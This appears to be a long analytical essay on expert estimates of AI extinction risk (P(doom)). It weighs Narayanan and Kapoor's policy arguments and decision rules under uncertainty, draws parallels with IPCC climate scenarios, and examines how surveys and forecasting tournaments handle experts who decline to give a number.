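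Cowen has a better argument than the one Alexander attacks. People who couldn't foresee what fire would do were still right, on balance, to use it, so perhaps going ahead is a good policy when nobody can foresee the results. This argument doesn't require a figure for P(doom), but it works only if AI is similar to fire and the printing press in how badly it could go wrong, and anyone who assumes that has already made a rough estimate. Cowen also warns that destruction is easier to imagine than the ways a society might hold together, so people who argue about the future for long enough become pessimistic. That is a reason to give their forecasts less weight, but we can't work out from it how much less.

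Concluding from "we can't know" that AI development has to stop would be just as wrong, because stopping also has consequences that are hard to predict, including medicines that nobody discovers. Alexander doesn't make this mistake, because he gives his own estimate, a 33% chance that AI causes extinction.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor's advice assumes

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they call unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk". They don't conclude that all will be well, or want governments to do nothing. A reader asked in the comments whether uncertainty also counts against their own position. If nobody can estimate the risk, how can Narayanan and Kapoor be confident that restrictions would raise it?

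Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that it is often easier to tell whether something raises a risk than how large the risk is. A nurse may have no idea how likely a wound is to become infected and still know that a dirty bandage makes infection likelier. But she knows this from many other wounds, whereas the effect of restrictions on AI depends on how companies, governments and researchers in other countries respond. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI risk is hard to model because the unknowns concern "technological progress and governance", and the same unknowns determine what a restriction would do. They leave their argument for the claim to a later essay.

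Calling restrictions "unnecessary" is a different claim from calling them "likely to increase x-risk", and it needs its own support. Restrictions are unnecessary if the risk is low enough to accept, or if other measures would reduce it just as well. Either way, somebody has to judge how much risk is acceptable and whether the actual risk is below that level.

Their essay hints at how much risk they would accept. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, had described her views as techno-optimistic because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that this is about a thousand times higher than they would be comfortable calling techno-optimist, which puts their limit for the term near 0.015%. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% is about 25 times that limit. Narayanan and Kapoor were correcting Khan's use of a word, so 0.015% is neither their P(doom) nor a threshold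 they have proposed for policy. Still, their remark suggests that a risk well below 1% would worry them if they believed the number.

Other passages show more directly that probabilities matter to their policy views. They write that a 10% risk of AI extinction over a few decades would obviously make it a top priority for society. They also discuss a Metaculus forecast of a 96% chance that machines will match human intelligence before 2040. They say that if they accepted this as a forecast of artificial general intelligence, they would support making a safe transition to it a global priority. But they accept the 96% only for the question as Metaculus defines it, which is about exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They think this definition is too weak to matter much.

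So Narayanan and Kapoor would change their minds about policy if someone gave them a high probability they could trust. Until then, they recommend what would make sense if the risk were below 10%. The act-as-if objection is right about that, but their explanation for these recommendations doesn't depend on the risk being low.

### Who has to justify what

Narayanan and Kapoor think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict other people's freedom. They admit that forecasters might have reasons to underestimate the risk as well as to overestimate it. They leave the reasons for underestimating it out of their essay because people use high estimates to argue for restrictions, so those are the estimates that need defending.

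A burden of proof determines what to do when the evidence is inconclusive, so people can apply it without deciding what is true. A juror who thinks a defendant is 80% likely to be guilty should vote to acquit, and her vote doesn't amount to a claim that he is innocent. In the same way, someone can oppose a restriction on AI without believing that AI is safe.

The juror still has a threshold, however. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, she should convict only above 90%. Likewise, someone who considers a mistaken restriction ten times as bad as its ordinary harm could count the 1-unit rule as 10 units of harm, which would raise the threshold from 1% to 10%. The burden of proof can explain why somebody sets a high threshold, but they still need one.

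Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about public justification is different because it would apply even if a forecaster happened to be right. They hold that a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that stopped companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download would be asking those companies, and everyone who benefits from such models, to make a sacrifice, so it would owe them a better explanation than a forecaster's hunch. On this view, a minister who privately puts the chance of extinction at 30% should still not impose the restriction unless she can give the public good reasons for that estimate.

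Permitting a dangerous activity also affects people who never agreed to it. If a company builds superhuman AI because its managers consider the risk acceptable, everyone else is exposed to that risk, and reasonable people can reject the managers' belief too. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor if a government needs as strong a justification for allowing a danger as for forbidding one. Governments set different standards for different industries. They require drug companies to show that a medicine is safe before selling it, but don't require the same of most software companies.

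Governments also act on small probabilities in other fields. *Global-Change Scenarios*, a report of the US Climate Change Science Program, notes that health and safety regulators and national security planners routinely concentrate on disasters they consider much less than 1% likely. These regulators and planners often have better evidence for their probabilities than anyone has for AI extinction, though surely not always in national security.

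Narayanan and Kapoor accept that less burdensome measures need less justification. For instance, a government preparing for economic disruption doesn't have to convince every reasonable person that its forecasts are sound. They recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk of extinction is negligible. Better protection against hacking could be one such policy, since it also helps against ordinary criminals.

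This test rules out any measure that is worth having only because of the risk, even if the risk turns out to be large. At zero risk, the safety rule prevents no expected loss, so even the 0.005-unit version fails unless its other benefits are worth at least that much. The woman whose range starts at 0.01% would support that version without them. The reader who raised the question of uncertainty also asked whether policies shouldn't be helpful if the risk is *high*. At a 10% risk, a government that turns down the 1-unit rule gives up 10 units of expected benefit to save 1.

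### Choosing with a range

The woman with a range of 0.01% to 10% can decide how much to pay for safety in several ways. One is to act only when one option *dominates* the other, meaning that it does better at every probability in her range. She then supports the safety rule if it costs less than 0.01 units, opposes it if it costs more than 10 units, and is undecided in between.

She could instead compare the worst cases. Without the rule, the worst expected loss in her range is 10% of 1,000, or 100 units. With the rule, it is 9% of 1,000 plus the 1 unit lost by adopting the rule, or 91 units. She therefore supports the rule, and would do so as long as adopting it meant losing less than 10 units.

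She could also choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the alternative. Suppose the rule costs 7 units. If the risk is 0.01%, having the rule is 6.99 units worse than not having it. If the risk is 10%, not having the rule is 3 units worse, because it saves 7 units but gives up 10 units of benefit. The maximum regret is 6.99 units with the rule and 3 without it, so she opposes the rule.

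| Cost of the safety rule | Dominance | Worst case | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 units | Support | Support | Support |
| 1 unit | Undecided | Support | Support |
| 7 units | Undecided | Support | Oppose |
| 20 units | Oppose | Oppose | Oppose |

In this example, comparing worst cases leads to the same choices as believing the risk is exactly 10%, while minimising regret leads to the same choices as believing it is about 5%, the middle of the range. Both methods let her decide, but only by having her act on a single number. With the worst-case method, that number is the top of her range, which may be the part she has least evidence for. If she raised the top from 10% to 50%, she would be willing to pay up to 50 units instead of 10.

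Preparing for the worst doesn't always favour restrictions, either. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that restrictions would increase the risk. If she thinks the rule might either remove a tenth of the risk or add a tenth to it, her worst case is an 11% risk with the rule and 10% without it, so she should oppose the rule even if it costs nothing.

### When any risk above zero is enough

All these thresholds depend on counting extinction as a loss of 1,000 units. If extinction counts as a loss of a million units, a 1-unit rule that removes a tenth of the risk is worth having when the probability of extinction is above 0.001%, instead of 1%. As the loss grows without limit, the threshold approaches zero.

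Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness or suffering outweighs anything they give up in this life. Some people consider extinction almost immeasurably bad because it would prevent all the human lives, physical or simulated, that might otherwise exist. If the loss is infinite, Hassabis's "definitely non-zero" is enough to justify any safety measure, however expensive, that would reduce the risk at all. Nobody would need to give a P(doom) to support such a measure.

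But treating extinction as an infinite loss can justify almost anything. A laboratory could argue for building AI *faster*, because there is some chance that it will prevent a pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone. Both sides could then claim an infinite expected benefit. To choose between them, we would still have to judge probabilities, because we would need to decide whether building AI faster raises or lowers the total chance of extinction.

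The case for taking AI extinction seriously can be made without infinities. A 1% chance that eight billion people die is an expected loss of 80 million lives, even without counting future generations. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a 1% risk to billions of lives, even from a catastrophe short of extinction, would have drastic implications, such as spending far more on prevention or considering a halt to AI development. This is why it matters so much to them that nobody has a method for arriving at the 1%. Their comparison with Pascal's wager applies best to people who combine a tiny probability with an astronomical number of future lives, not to Hubinger or Hinton, who put the risk at 10% or more.

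It doesn't fit Gowers either, whose figure of eight million expected lives counts only people alive now. He joined the advisory panel of Tsimerman's Mathematical AI Safety Institute because he wanted many people to think about a problem with such high stakes. That seems reasonable for someone whose estimate of the risk spans a wide range, because a research institute requires the world to give up very little. Tsimerman readily admits that an international treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more for safety, at least in the short term. But a treaty would also require the world to give up far more, so people need a higher or more precise estimate of the risk before they can support one.

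### The climate scientists who declined

Climate experts had a similar argument in 2001. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, had just published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. In the most prominent scenarios, emissions in 2100 ranged from about 5 to 30 billion tonnes of carbon a year. According to the IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, the scenarios "are not assigned probabilities of occurrence".

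The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), an article in *Nature*, because he wanted to know how likely the different outcomes were. According to *Conditional probabilistic estimates of 21st century greenhouse gas emissions* (van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues, 2008), Schneider and others argued that governments need probabilities to decide how to respond. They also argued that, even if those probabilities are subjective, experts are better placed to estimate them than the people who use their work.

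Grubler and Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied in the same journal two months later with *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They wanted researchers to study all the possible outcomes and not guess which was most likely. They thought societies were fundamentally different from the systems natural scientists study, and that experts who put probabilities on things they know nothing about only hide their ignorance. Narayanan and Kapoor make much the same complaint about AI.

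Other people soon supplied the missing numbers. To calculate how likely various amounts of warming were, the climate scientists Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper later that year treated all the scenarios as equally likely. The scenario writers had called the six main scenarios "equally sound", but had explicitly denied that this meant equally likely. *Global-Change Scenarios* describes users who judged likelihood by counting scenarios, or by spreading the probability evenly over the whole range. It concludes that experts who keep their judgements of likelihood to themselves may be withholding information that users need. It favours experts giving wider ranges over giving none, though it concedes that a very wide range may be useless. It finds the case for probabilities strongest when a scenario is mainly about one measurable quantity, and weakest when it is a complicated story about society. AI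 extinction is a single outcome, but any forecast of it depends on a complicated story.

The IPCC did make some judgements about likelihood. It left out what it called outlying "surprise" or "disaster" scenarios, and it must have thought the others plausible enough to be worth studying. Climate modellers still judge probability without giving a number. *Scientists Rule Out a Worst-Case Climate Scenario* (Cockerill, 2026) reports that they have dropped their highest emissions scenario because they now consider it "implausible".

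But the IPCC, which gave its scenarios no probabilities, also told readers not to treat them as policy recommendations. Narayanan and Kapoor are less consistent, because they reject probabilities of AI extinction and still advise governments against restricting AI.

Van Vuuren and colleagues tried a compromise. They estimated how likely different levels of emissions were within each of the IPCC's main storylines, but not how likely each storyline was. Overall, they estimated that carbon dioxide emissions over the century would total between 800 and 2,500 billion tonnes of carbon without climate policy. An AI researcher could similarly refuse to say whether governments will regulate AI strictly, and estimate the chance of extinction both with and without strict regulation. This would probably help less than it does with emissions, because the researcher would still have to estimate the hardest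 part, which is what would go wrong once powerful AI existed. In the tournament explanations that Narayanan and Kapoor read, that was where forecasters especially lacked quantitative models.

Nakicenovic later helped propose that governments instead start with a policy and ask how likely a bad outcome would have to be to justify abandoning it (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004, *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*). Analysts simulate thousands of possible futures on a computer and separate those in which the policy works well from those in which it works badly. They can then look for cheap ways to protect against the bad ones. In one study of emissions cuts, the best near-term strategy depended mainly on two uncertainties, whether climate change would do drastic damage and whether the climate would become highly variable, so the analysts could leave many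 other probabilities unestimated.

With AI, this would mean asking researchers whether the risk is above, say, 1%, instead of asking for their P(doom). Someone who couldn't choose between 2% and 20% could still answer yes. Lempert and colleagues admit that their approach is in many respects more subjective than the usual one. Analysts have to choose which futures to simulate, and decision-makers which dangers to stay exposed to.

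The strategies in the emissions study also included warning signs for when governments should cut emissions faster or more slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want governments to respond more readily to new evidence about AI. This is sensible, provided that smaller disasters come before one that could cause extinction.

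## What do surveys and forecasting tournaments do with experts who will not answer?

Hassabis turned the question down in an interview, so his refusal and his reason are on record. If a survey team had emailed him the same question and he had deleted the message, nobody would know whether he objected to it or was busy. Statisticians call it unit non-response when an invited person doesn't take part at all, and item non-response when a person takes part but leaves a particular question blank. Experts who think P(doom) has no basis may do either. They may also abandon a survey halfway through, or enter a figure they don't believe because the form requires one. Published results would then count that figure as a sincere P(doom), and readers couldn't tell the difference.

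### Surveys since 2024

AI Impacts, the research group behind Katja Grace's surveys of AI researchers, has run four, most recently in 2024. In October 2025, Grace wrote in *FAQ*, a defence of her methods, that the results of the 2024 survey were "coming soon", but the AI Impacts blog still listed none in January 2026. Benjamin Todd cites a December 2024 survey on when AI would solve a famous mathematics problem. This may be the same survey, but the figure he cites is not about extinction.

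In a newer project, the Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and the general public every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The panel, called LEAP, will run for three years (*Introducing LEAP*). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts answered that round in August and September 2025: 97 research staff at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people working in industry. The panel's median for "experts" therefore mostly reflects the opinions of people who don't do machine learning research.

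LEAP's ninth wave, in May and June 2026, was about major risks. In the main question, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely an AI-related catastrophe is to kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, rather than how likely extinction is. Panellists answered separately for slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030.

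| Median expert's probability of such a catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

This format may help a researcher who refuses because the answer depends on what kind of AI people build, since the question now specifies the kind. It doesn't help one who thinks a number would be unjustified in either scenario. The panel does let people express uncertainty about when something will happen. For example, the median expert gave a 25% chance that a major government would restrict the release of an AI system by 2028, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2034. But for a catastrophe, the institute reports one probability per scenario and deadline, so an expert whose honest answer was "somewhere between 0.1% and 20%" would presumably have had to choose a single number.

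The institute's summary of the ninth wave doesn't report how many experts answered, how many skipped the catastrophe question or how many entered zero. The biggest loss of experts who refuse to give a number probably came earlier, during recruitment, because someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view of forecasts has little reason to sign up for three years of monthly forecasts.

One of LEAP's early questions asked panellists to predict how other people would judge the pace of AI progress. The institute at first reported the answers as the panellists' own probabilities, then corrected its report after readers objected. An expert who refuses to give a probability could answer the question as asked without contradicting himself, because predicting what other people will say doesn't require an opinion about whether they're right.

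The chart of expert estimates that Scribner reproduced, with its 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, comes from another recent project. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland consulted 272 specialists from 37 countries, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts rate each risk anonymously, read their peers' reasoning and then revise their ratings. They held three rounds in late 2025, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The method is meant for fields with little hard data, where refusers say nobody should produce numbers, so a refuser would have had to set that objection aside in every round to take part.

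### A survey that didn't ask for a number

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked people how much they agreed with nine statements and did not ask for a P(doom). He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, and 111 responded. They rated each statement on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", read a short text about AI, and then rated the statements again.

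About 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". These figures add up to 120%, so if the same people rated both statements, at least a fifth of them agreed with both. The two views are compatible. Narayanan and Kapoor, for instance, think the published estimates are too high but accept that an existential risk could be real before anyone has firm evidence of it. If a survey had asked them only for a percentage, they would have had to leave the answer blank.

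But Field's results don't show how many of his respondents would have refused. He used a language model to extract the statements from objections raised in 42 earlier interviews with AI researchers. They include "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" and "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". The claim that nobody can estimate the risk is not among the nine. The closest is a free-text comment from a respondent who complained that the assigned text extrapolated from a graph, and said that trends "cannot be used to predict the future". Respondents could choose the middle of the scale either because they had no opinion or because they objected to the statement.

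Field reports that 87 of the 111 got past the reading into the final third of the survey. He doesn't say how many skipped individual questions, but his percentages indicate roughly how many answered the one about their job. He reports that 66.3% of respondents were academics and 9.3% were AI safety researchers. No whole number of people out of 111 gives either figure, but 57 and 8 out of 86 give both. So about 25 people had either left by then or skipped the question. The average ratings he gives for safety researchers all fit a group of seven.

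He warns that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond, and sceptics less likely. Some of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme he took part in, so they had another reason to help.

### How people left the 2023 survey

The best-documented survey is still the one AI Impacts ran in October 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues. They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066, of which 18,459 worked. They described the topic only as the future of AI progress, sent an announcement and at least four reminders, and offered $50 for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. In an earlier trial on small groups, people who were offered payment responded much more often than those who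 weren't. In the full survey, 15% took part.

Surveys and forecasting tournaments can provide a good deal of information about when the experts who didn't answer dropped out. Grace reports that around 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. Since 2,778 people did answer, about 490 must have done so.

| Stage of the 2023 survey | People |
|---|---|
| Working email addresses | 18,459 |
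| Looked at the questions (calculated from Grace's 15%) | about 3,270 |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 |
| Gave a usable answer on the long-run impact of AI | 2,704 |
| Gave a usable answer to a question specifically about extinction | 2,637 |

Only 141 participants are missing from the last row, about 5% of those who took part. But 15,681 people with working addresses never took part, more than a hundred times as many. Grace's team randomly gave each participant one of three questions about extinction, so each question was answered by only about a quarter or half of the participants. Critics who accused the survey of hiding many skipped questions had misread it.

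The 490 people who looked at the survey and left saw at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Nobody asked them why they left. Some may have been refusers who expected a question about extinction, while others probably saw a long list of questions and decided that $50 wasn't worth it.

A larger share of participants dropped out of the 2022 survey than the 2023 one. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025 journal version) reports that 738 researchers, or 17% of those contacted, took part in 2022, and 536 of them (73%) finished, compared with 95% in 2023. Grace's assurance that hardly anyone dropped out is about the 2023 survey and would not be true of the 2022 one.

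If people who thought the risk negligible had been leaving the 2022 survey early, the estimates should have fallen in 2023, when nearly everybody stayed to the end. The average probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome did fall, from 14% to 9%, but the average answer to the most general question about extinction hardly changed, from 15.7% to 16.2%. The comparison can't settle whether early departures had raised the 2022 estimates, because the team also invited authors from four more venues in 2023, and ChatGPT had come out between the two surveys.

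### What the answer boxes accepted

Participants in the 2023 survey could skip every question except one. It asked them to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to judge how good or bad this would be for humanity in the long run. They had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Everyone who saw the question answered it, which Grace and colleagues attribute to participants being unable to continue without answering.

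This question therefore has no item non-response, and a refuser who wanted to finish the survey had to make up an answer. He might have put 20% on each outcome to show that he had no idea, which would have placed him among the 38% of participants who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Or he might have put 100% on "more or less neutral", which would have counted him as an expert who gave extinction a probability of zero. Grace and colleagues don't report how often participants gave either answer.

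Participants could leave the three questions specifically about extinction blank. If they typed words instead of a number, Grace and colleagues deleted the answer unless its meaning was clear. They changed "10%" to 10 and "<20" to 20, so they would presumably have recorded "<1" as 1%, which overstates the respondent's estimate. They would have deleted a comment such as "nobody can know this". They don't say how many answers they deleted, but it can't have been more than the 141 missing from the last row of the table, and most of those participants probably left the box empty or had already left the survey.

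Grace and colleagues treated questions about dates differently. Some participants wrote "never" or "infinity" when asked how many years AI would take to reach a milestone, and the researchers recorded these answers as 100 million years. That works because "never" is an extreme position on the same scale as "20 years". They had no similar number to substitute for a refusal to estimate a probability, because a refusal has no place on the scale from 0 to 100%.

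Grace and colleagues don't report how many people answered zero either, although anyone could count them in the public anonymised data. In the published summary, the middle half of the answers to the question about extinction within 100 years spans 19.9 percentage points. People tend to give round numbers, so the range most likely runs from 0.1% to 20%. If so, about a quarter of the participants who got this question answered 0.1% or less. People who share LeCun's view are evidently willing to fill in surveys, and their answers count in the medians.

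### Three wordings and a bolt of lightning

All three questions were about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the first, the cause was future AI advances. In the second, it was people's inability to control future advanced AI systems. The third was the same as the first but added "within the next 100 years".

| Cause and deadline | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
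|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The means are far above the medians because some people gave very high numbers.

The answers in the second row are higher, which is odd because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could end in extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Each participant saw only one version, so no one contradicted themselves, but the difference between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The medians in 2022 were also 5% and 10%. Naming a mechanism seems to make the disaster easier to imagine, and people then rate it as more likely.

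The same participants were even less consistent about dates. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better than people by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines could do every *occupation* only by 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, and Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap of about 70 years.

The most extreme case comes from a separate survey of college-educated members of the public, run by the organisers of the 2022 forecasting tournament. One group saw examples of very unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people who got the usual question. Grace doubts that AI researchers' answers are off by nearly as much. She argues that a researcher who meant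 one in a million and felt obliged to enter a whole number would have typed 0 or 1, not 5. That seems right for people who have a tiny number in mind. It is less clear what people with no number in mind would type, and they may well enter 5% to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

She also replies to people who say that AI experts have no valid basis for such predictions. She first says that the public had often heard that nobody working in AI worried about extinction, and the survey showed this to be false. This is a good defence even if every number is badly wrong, because it uses them only as evidence of worry. She also argues that governments rely on guesses about the future whatever they do, so they may as well hear guesses from people who know the field. She still wants people to treat the results as rough estimates and to respond with more careful analysis instead of acting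 on the exact figures.

### Checking for bias without the missing opinions

Grace and colleagues looked up public information about 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. Compared with the average invited person, women were 66% as likely to respond, people working in industry 61%, people with at least 1,000 citations 69%, and people in Asia 84%. The pattern was similar among the 2,652 authors contacted for a 2019 survey. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that those who responded had a lower h-index, a measure of how much other researchers cite a person's work, and were more likely to be academics.

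So the surveys tend to miss well-known researchers and people at companies. Hassabis and LeCun were both well known and working at companies in 2023. This needn't distort the medians, because seniority made little difference to how likely participants thought an extremely bad outcome was, and people in industry and academia gave the same median for extinction. But those comparisons include only people who answered, so they can't show whether famous researchers are more likely to think the question has no answer.

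Grace gives three further reasons for thinking the bias is small. The first is that very few people quit the survey after starting it. If many researchers disliked questions about extinction enough to decline the invitation, she argues, many others should have quit when they reached those questions. This argument has some weight, because the invitation was vague and most participants would not have expected them. However, those people had already spent several minutes on the survey and were expecting $50, and typing a number they didn't believe would have taken less effort than leaving on principle.

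Her second reason is that few participants were activists. Only 10.3% said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. Her third is that the median is still 5% among people who had thought about this "a little" or "very little". This is good evidence that worried researchers didn't produce the result by flooding the survey. But refusers affect the result by being missing from the survey, and removing the people who had thought most about the subject doesn't correct for their absence. A critic could also argue that if people who had thought little about the question give the same median as the full sample, the 5% may owe very little to expertise.

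Even so, Grace is convincing about the people who took part. She calculates that if all the missing answers within the survey had come from the least concerned participants, the medians would stay at 5%. The views of the much larger number of people who never answered any questions remain uncertain.

### Asking people why they didn't answer

In 2024, AI Impacts tried to learn about non-respondents by adding a link that let people say quickly why they were declining. Out of tens of thousands of people invited, twelve used it. Two of them gave reasons connected with their opinions, among others. One didn't want the survey to help the campaign for slowing AI down, and the other thought that long-term risks were taking attention away from "systemic problems", which is the distraction objection. Grace mentions nobody who declined because the numbers have no basis, but we can infer almost nothing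 from that with only twelve replies. This method is also likely to get few replies, because people who won't fill in one questionnaire are unlikely to fill in another about why.

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, had tried harder ten years earlier to get replies from reluctant experts. In 2012 and 2013 they invited 549 people from four groups, including the 100 most cited living authors in AI, and 170 responded. In their letter to the most cited authors, they asked for a reply "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided".

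Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and one of the best-known critics of AI research, refused to take Müller and Bostrom's survey. He wrote back that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire", and that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided and ignored the failure of all work in AI. Müller and Bostrom printed his reply with his permission, so this is a rare survey refusal with a name and a reason attached. Dreyfus did not claim that the probability is unknowable, and he sounds much more like someone with a near-zero estimate who thought that answering would make the question seem respectable.

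Müller and Bostrom then picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from a philosophy conference and 17 from the most cited authors, and pressed them by personal email to take part. Three agreed. The philosopher's dates for human-level AI were mostly later than his group's medians, while the two highly cited authors expected it earlier than their group's medians. Müller and Bostrom concluded that they had found no support for the worry that sceptics were staying away, though they admitted that the sample was very small. A worse problem is that the three who agreed may resemble the original respondents more than they resemble the 25 who still refused, who are the people we most want to know about.

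Some sceptics who did take part were also left out of the results. Müller and Bostrom asked for the years by which the chance of human-level AI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and offered a box marked "never". At the 90% level, 28 respondents (16.5%) ticked it. Müller and Bostrom excluded these answers when they calculated the median year for that level, 2075. But "never" is a valid answer, and it is later than any year a respondent could give. Replacing it with 100 million years, as AI Impacts does, is clumsy but at least keeps these people on the correct side of the median.

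Survey organisers haven't always required numbers. The AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists in the early 1970s and asked some of them about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it "negligible", and most of the rest called it "substantial". Experts who refuse to give a percentage would have found these words easier to accept, but nobody can now tell whether "negligible" meant 1% or one in a billion.

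### The tournament's dropouts

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had to do much more than respondents to any of these surveys. It ran from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. In four stages, the 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts, wrote explanations, tried to persuade one another and revised their numbers. They competed in teams for cash prizes, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes, and the organisers hoped that the two groups would end up agreeing.

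The AI experts' median probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less. Grace and colleagues list medians of 2% for experts on nuclear and biological risks and 4.75% for people who study existential risk in general.

The AI experts' median of 3% is imprecise because there were few of them. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.49% to 10%, which overlaps slightly with the superforecasters' interval of 0.10% to 0.75%. Such intervals account for chance in who ends up in a small sample, but not for how experts who would never enter a forecasting tournament might differ from those who did.

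Experts who refuse to give numbers could go missing from the tournament's results at several stages. The organisers found it hard to recruit experts who would commit to months of work, and anyone who considered such forecasts worthless had good reason to decline. Those who entered had to give some numbers, because some questions were compulsory. On biological risks, for example, three of the fourteen questions were compulsory and participants could choose among the rest. Participants could also leave partway through, and the reported dropout rates were 51% for the experts and 19% for the superforecasters.

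Superforecasters unsurprisingly stayed, since they enjoy forecasting, are good at it, and many had belonged to that community for years. An academic with a laboratory to run had to give up evenings for something that would do little for her career. So most of the difference between 51% and 19% may have nothing to do with anyone's opinion of P(doom). But opinions did play some part. One participant, neither an expert nor a superforecaster, later wrote that scepticism about forecasting tournaments might have been a large part of why they lost interest. They felt that being asked when dozens of different things would cause human extinction was like being steered towards an answer.

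The experts who stayed are an unusual group, then, but it is hard to say whether this raises or lowers the median forecast. People who consider extinction by AI a serious possibility have more reason to spend months on the tournament, which would push the median up. But someone who is certain that AI will kill everybody may see no point in a tournament about the year 2100.

The organisers accepted near-zero estimates. By one count of the tournament's data, seven participants put the chance of AI extinction at exactly zero, and about one in twenty of the others put it below one in a million. Someone with LeCun's views could have comfortably taken part throughout.

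Reciprocal scoring may have allowed some refusers to stay in the tournament, since it rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers. Someone who thought all such numbers were baseless could have read his colleagues' arguments, guessed that their median would be around 1%, and honestly entered that figure. His entry would have been a prediction of the other participants' answers, but the published median would have included it as a probability of human extinction.

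## How should refusals be counted when groups of experts are compared?

In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. The organisers counted a fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction. Only 29 AI experts and 88 superforecasters answered this question, according to a post that Rose Hadshar wrote with the organisers. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion. They treat the gap as a disagreement between the groups, but a gap can also depend on who gave a number. With only 29 experts, a dozen refusals could change the comparison considerably, depending on how an analyst counts them.

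### Five ways to record a refusal

Suppose another 14 AI experts had taken part and declined to give a probability, bringing the total to 43 experts, about a third of them refusers.

Most analysts would leave out the 14 refusers, and the median would stay at 3%. Statisticians call the assumption behind this "missing at random", meaning that whether a person answers has nothing to do with what the answer would have been. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024) calls a version of it implausible for people who don't take part in voluntary surveys, although survey designers routinely rely on it. But a median requires only the weaker assumption that as many refusers are above 3% as below it. If seven of the 14 privately thought the risk was zero and the other seven thought it was 50%, leaving them out would still give the right median, even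 though their views would be quite unlike those of the experts who answered.

An analyst could instead record each refusal as zero, on the theory that anyone who took the danger seriously would say so. This would misrepresent Hassabis, who refused to give a number but called the risk probably non-negligible, and anyone who keeps a high number private for fear of causing panic.

Recording a refusal as a wide range, such as 0.1% to 10%, seems fairer to people who object to false precision, but the analyst still needs one number per person to calculate a median, and she will be tempted to use the middle of the range. The ordinary midpoint is about 5%. The geometric midpoint, which is ten times the bottom of the range and a tenth of the top, is 1%. Whichever she picks becomes the experts' new median, because the middle half of the 29 answers runs from 0.25% to 12%, and 14 identical entries anywhere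 between those figures would fill the centre of the list.

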